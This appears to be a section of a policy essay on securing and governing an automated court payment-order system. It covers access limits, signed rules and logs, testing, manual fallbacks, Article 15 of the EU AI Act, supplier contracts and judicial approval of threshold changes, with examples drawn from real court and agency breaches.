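The first safeguard is least access, which means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. The software that looks up the café's address doesn't need to open sealed family files, and a supplier's engineer can usually work with invented claims. After the attacks in the US, more than 20 federal courts let lawyers keep filing sealed documents electronically but barred everyone from viewing them that way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). The Southern District of Florida went further and required paper copies of sealed criminal documents. The inconvenience is tolerable because sealed files are few, but a court couldn't handle 10,000 payment orders this way.

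The court should then separate the filing website from the program that decides claims. The public has to be able to reach the website, so the court should assume that someone will eventually break into it. The website should pass claims to the program through a narrow, monitored connection and have no access to the rules, the signing keys or the enforcement link. A similar separation limited the damage when a hacker got into the website of ACRO, Britain's criminal records office. *ACRO reprimanded following cyber security failings*, a notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, credits the divided network with keeping the hacker out of the core systems. Up to 10,920 people may still have been affected, because the website itself held sensitive data.

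Digital signatures make alterations to the system and its records visible, because a signature no longer matches if anyone changes a single character of what was signed. The court signs each version of the rules and the model that its judges approve, and the program runs no others. Each order should carry a signature and a record of the version that produced it. When the café owner files a receipt, the court can send her a short code calculated from the file, so that she can later prove what she filed. A signature can't show that a rule is correct. It also gives no protection if the intruder has the signing key, so the court should keep the key away from the supplier's systems and require two people to act together to use it.

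The program should send each log entry to a second institution, such as the state audit office, as soon as it writes it. The supplier can add entries but can't change or delete any. The statistician should draw the audit sample from this copy, which would defeat the fraudster with the 300 invented claims as long as the program had logged them. Someone outside the supplier can also compare the log with records the program doesn't control. If the log shows 400 orders and the post office delivered 412 letters, the court needs to explain the other 12 before anyone can enforce them. A person also has to read the security alerts, since ACRO had some that could have exposed the hacker earlier but didn't investigate them adequately.

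Independent testers should try to break into the system before launch and after major changes. Their tests should cover the filing route and check whether the supervising judge notices altered settings. They should report to both the judges' panel and the supplier, with a deadline for each repair, because a finding without one achieves little. The Legal Aid Agency's system had been on the government's risk register since 2021. City AM's *Scathing report blames MoJ for wasting public funds and failing justice system* reports that the Ministry of Justice spent over £50 million on improvements, which a parliamentary committee found "insufficient" to keep the hackers out. If the supplier misses the deadline for repairing a serious weakness, the program should stop until the repair is done.

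The court needs a manual fallback if the system fails. The Legal Aid Agency had no digital disaster recovery plan, according to the Law Gazette. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the court clerk's office switched to paper after a cybersecurity incident on Thanksgiving Day. CBS News' *Cook County Circuit Court Clerk hit with service disruption after cybersecurity incident* reports that hearings were to go ahead as planned, with longer waits for filings and records. The hearings could go ahead because people still held them. A court whose program issues all its payment orders would need trained staff, paper forms and an offline list of open claims and deadlines. It should rehearse the switch to manual work at least once a year.

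Courts also need a fallback for sending notices. In October 2026, an attack on the contractor BAE Systems disrupted the centre that sends notices for every US federal bankruptcy court (US Courts, *Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Bankruptcy Court Operations*, 2026). At least 14 states reported delays, temporary procedures or postponed proceedings (Cybernews, *Cyberattack throws US bankruptcy courts into chaos nationwide*). The centre was working again by 29 October (Russ, *US Bankruptcy Noticing System Back Up After Cyber Event*, 2026).

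A two-week gap like this would be particularly dangerous for automated payment orders. If the program kept issuing orders while the letters sat in a queue, a German debtor's two weeks to object could appear to have passed before she received the order. The program should therefore stop issuing orders when letters are not going out, and no deadline should run until the court has proof of delivery.

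The court has to recheck the orders it issued during an attack. It should start from the earliest date the intruder could have got in, rather than the date the intrusion was discovered. At 10,000 claims a year, an intrusion as long as the one at the Legal Aid Agency would cover about 3,100 claims. Reading them in full would take a judge 775 hours.

There's a faster way if the court has kept signed copies of the original filings:

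1. Suspend enforcement of all 3,100 claims.
2. Check that the filings still match their signatures.
3. Rerun the claims with the approved version of the program on a clean computer.
4. Have a judge read every claim whose result changes, and a random sample of the others.

If 60 results change, the judge needs 15 hours to review them at 15 minutes each. Rerunning the program without the signed originals proves little, because it may repeat the intruder's false facts.

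### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems with an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout the system's life. The article, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, also requires them to state the accuracy levels, and how they measured them, in the instructions for use. A court can compare those figures with the results of its own trial of the system.

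Robustness means coping with errors and faults, such as an unreadable scan or a register that's offline. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve it, but Article 15 doesn't require them. If a system continues to learn in use, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased results feed back into later decisions. A program that learned from its own unopposed payment orders would have this problem, because it could treat a debtor's silence as proof that the debt was real.

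On cybersecurity, the system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, results or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against several kinds of attack that are specific to AI:

- **Data poisoning:** someone manipulates the examples from which the model learns.
- **Model poisoning:** someone tampers with a ready-made component before the provider builds it into the system.
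- **Adversarial examples:** someone designs an input, such as a filed document, to make the model err.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** someone gets the system to reveal information it should keep secret.

These duties are sensible but vague. "Appropriate" could mean 95% accuracy or 99.9%, and Article 15 leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the European Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A court should put its own figures in the contract, such as a maximum error rate and how many hours the supplier has to restore the service.

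The cybersecurity duty covers interference by unauthorised third parties, so it doesn't obviously apply when a ministry official or a supplier's engineer changes a threshold with a valid password. This gap is especially important for courts, and only the court's own rules on who may approve changes can address it.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI, and generally not before December 2027. Data protection law already requires appropriate security, including for rule-based software that handles personal data. The British regulator fined the water company £963,900 for failing to meet that standard, mostly because of basic faults in monitoring, access and software updates.

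### Control over suppliers

A court's files can be stolen through a supplier even when the court's own networks are secure. In March 2026, an intruder got into Thomson Reuters' cloud, not the courts' networks, and took files from C-Track, a case management system the company runs for courts in the US and Canada. According to Help Net Security's *Thomson Reuters reveals breach that exposed U.S. and Canadian court records* (2026), the breach affected courts in at least 12 states, the US Virgin Islands and Ontario, and may have exposed sealed information at some of them.

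Thomson Reuters discovered the intrusion on 30 June. It notified Ontario's Ministry of the Attorney General on 23 July, according to TechRadar's *Thomson Reuters hit by cyberattack*, and made the breach public on 2 September. The company may not have known at first which courts to notify, because investigations take time. But a program that issues orders overnight could issue thousands in 23 days, so a court that relies on one needs to hear of a suspected breach well before the supplier confirms it.

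The contract is the best place to settle this, because the court has little leverage once it depends on the system.

| Term | What to require | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | The court's experts can inspect the code, settings, logs and subcontractors | The supplier can't refuse by citing trade secrets |
| Notice of attacks | A call to the supervising judge within 24 hours of a suspicion | The judge can stop the program before the next orders go out |
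| Notice of model changes | 60 days' warning and a description of each change | A new version may decide old cases differently |
| Retesting | The new version must pass the court's tests before it handles real claims | Better average accuracy can hide new mistakes |
| Data location | Named countries for storage, backups and remote access | Foreign authorities may be able to demand the data |
| Exit | Files, rules and logs in a usable format, and continued access to old versions | The court can change supplier and still recheck old orders |

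Retesting should compare results claim by claim. Suppose a court runs 2,000 closed claims through the old and new versions. The new one corrects 30 mistakes but gets 12 claims wrong that the old one got right. A judge should read those 12 claims, even though the new version is better overall, with 18 fewer mistakes. If 10 of them involve handwritten receipts, the update has shifted errors onto people who keep their records on paper.

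Freezing the program for a year leaves known security weaknesses open, but accepting every update at once may change how the program decides claims overnight. The contract should allow urgent security repairs immediately, provided the court reruns its test claims the same day, and require approval before any change that affects decisions. It must also name the person who installs the repairs. ACRO had hired outside companies for this kind of work but had not made clear who was responsible for spotting critical updates to its website software.

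A language model that the court uses through a supplier's online service is harder to control, because the supplier may change or withdraw it. The court should either run its own copy or have a written guarantee that the version won't change without notice. Otherwise, the court may unknowingly use a different version from the one its judges approved.

A small court may struggle to get these terms. MacKenzie (2025), in *Part Six*, warns that a handful of companies and countries dominate AI, and recommends transparent procurement and local oversight. Courts that buy together can bargain better, but they then share the same weaknesses, as the C-Track customers found. They could reduce this risk by negotiating one contract while keeping their data and signing keys separate.

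### Who may change a threshold

In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the referral triggers caught 360 of the 400 with major defects and sent 960 sound ones to the judge. Suppose the ministry runs the program and an official raises the referral threshold to save money. The triggers now catch 280 of the claims with major defects and refer 384 sound ones.

| | Original threshold | Raised threshold |
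|---|---|---|
| Claims referred to the judge | 1,320 | 664 |
| Hours the judge needs for them | 330 | 166 |
| Defective claims that lead to automatic orders | 40 | 120 |

The change saves 164 hours and produces 80 more wrong orders a year. The official may honestly see it as an efficiency measure. The result would be the same if the official wanted to help creditors, and no one could tell the motive from the settings alone.

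The court's control over the system matters more when the state is a party. If the program accepts documents from public authorities without the checks it applies to everyone else, the government has given itself an advantage in court. Suppliers can also have conflicts of interest. A supplier paid for each completed order loses money whenever a case is referred to a judge, and one that also sells software to debt collectors has a reason to please them. Software can also put pressure on judges, as China's warnings about unusual sentences may do.

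The random audit offers some protection. With 120 unreferred defects, an audit of 650 claims would find about eight a year instead of three, enough to require the program to stop. But this works only if the official can't also raise the stopping limit or shrink the audit.

Any change that can affect who wins, which claims reach a judge, or what evidence the judge sees should require approval from a panel of judges. This includes changes that look harmless, such as instructing a language model to keep its summaries short. The supplier can propose and install a change, but only the panel can activate it, using the court's signing key. Changes to the screen layout don't usually need the panel's approval, unless they make the objection form harder to find.

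Before voting, the panel should see how the change would have affected a set of closed claims, including the results for people without lawyers. The court should then publish the decision and its reasons, but not the exact threshold.

The legislature still decides which claims a program may handle, and the ministry can still set the budget. The panel decides how the program applies the law within those limits. Judges may need technical advice to do this well, and an adviser from the supplier isn't good enough.

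Judges also have an interest in where the threshold is set, because a panel with a backlog has reason to refer fewer claims. The published reasons and the outside audit are therefore checks on the judges as well as on the ministry. The ministry can create a backlog by cutting posts until the judges can't keep up with referrals. If that happens, the program should take fewer claims, and the threshold should stay where it is.
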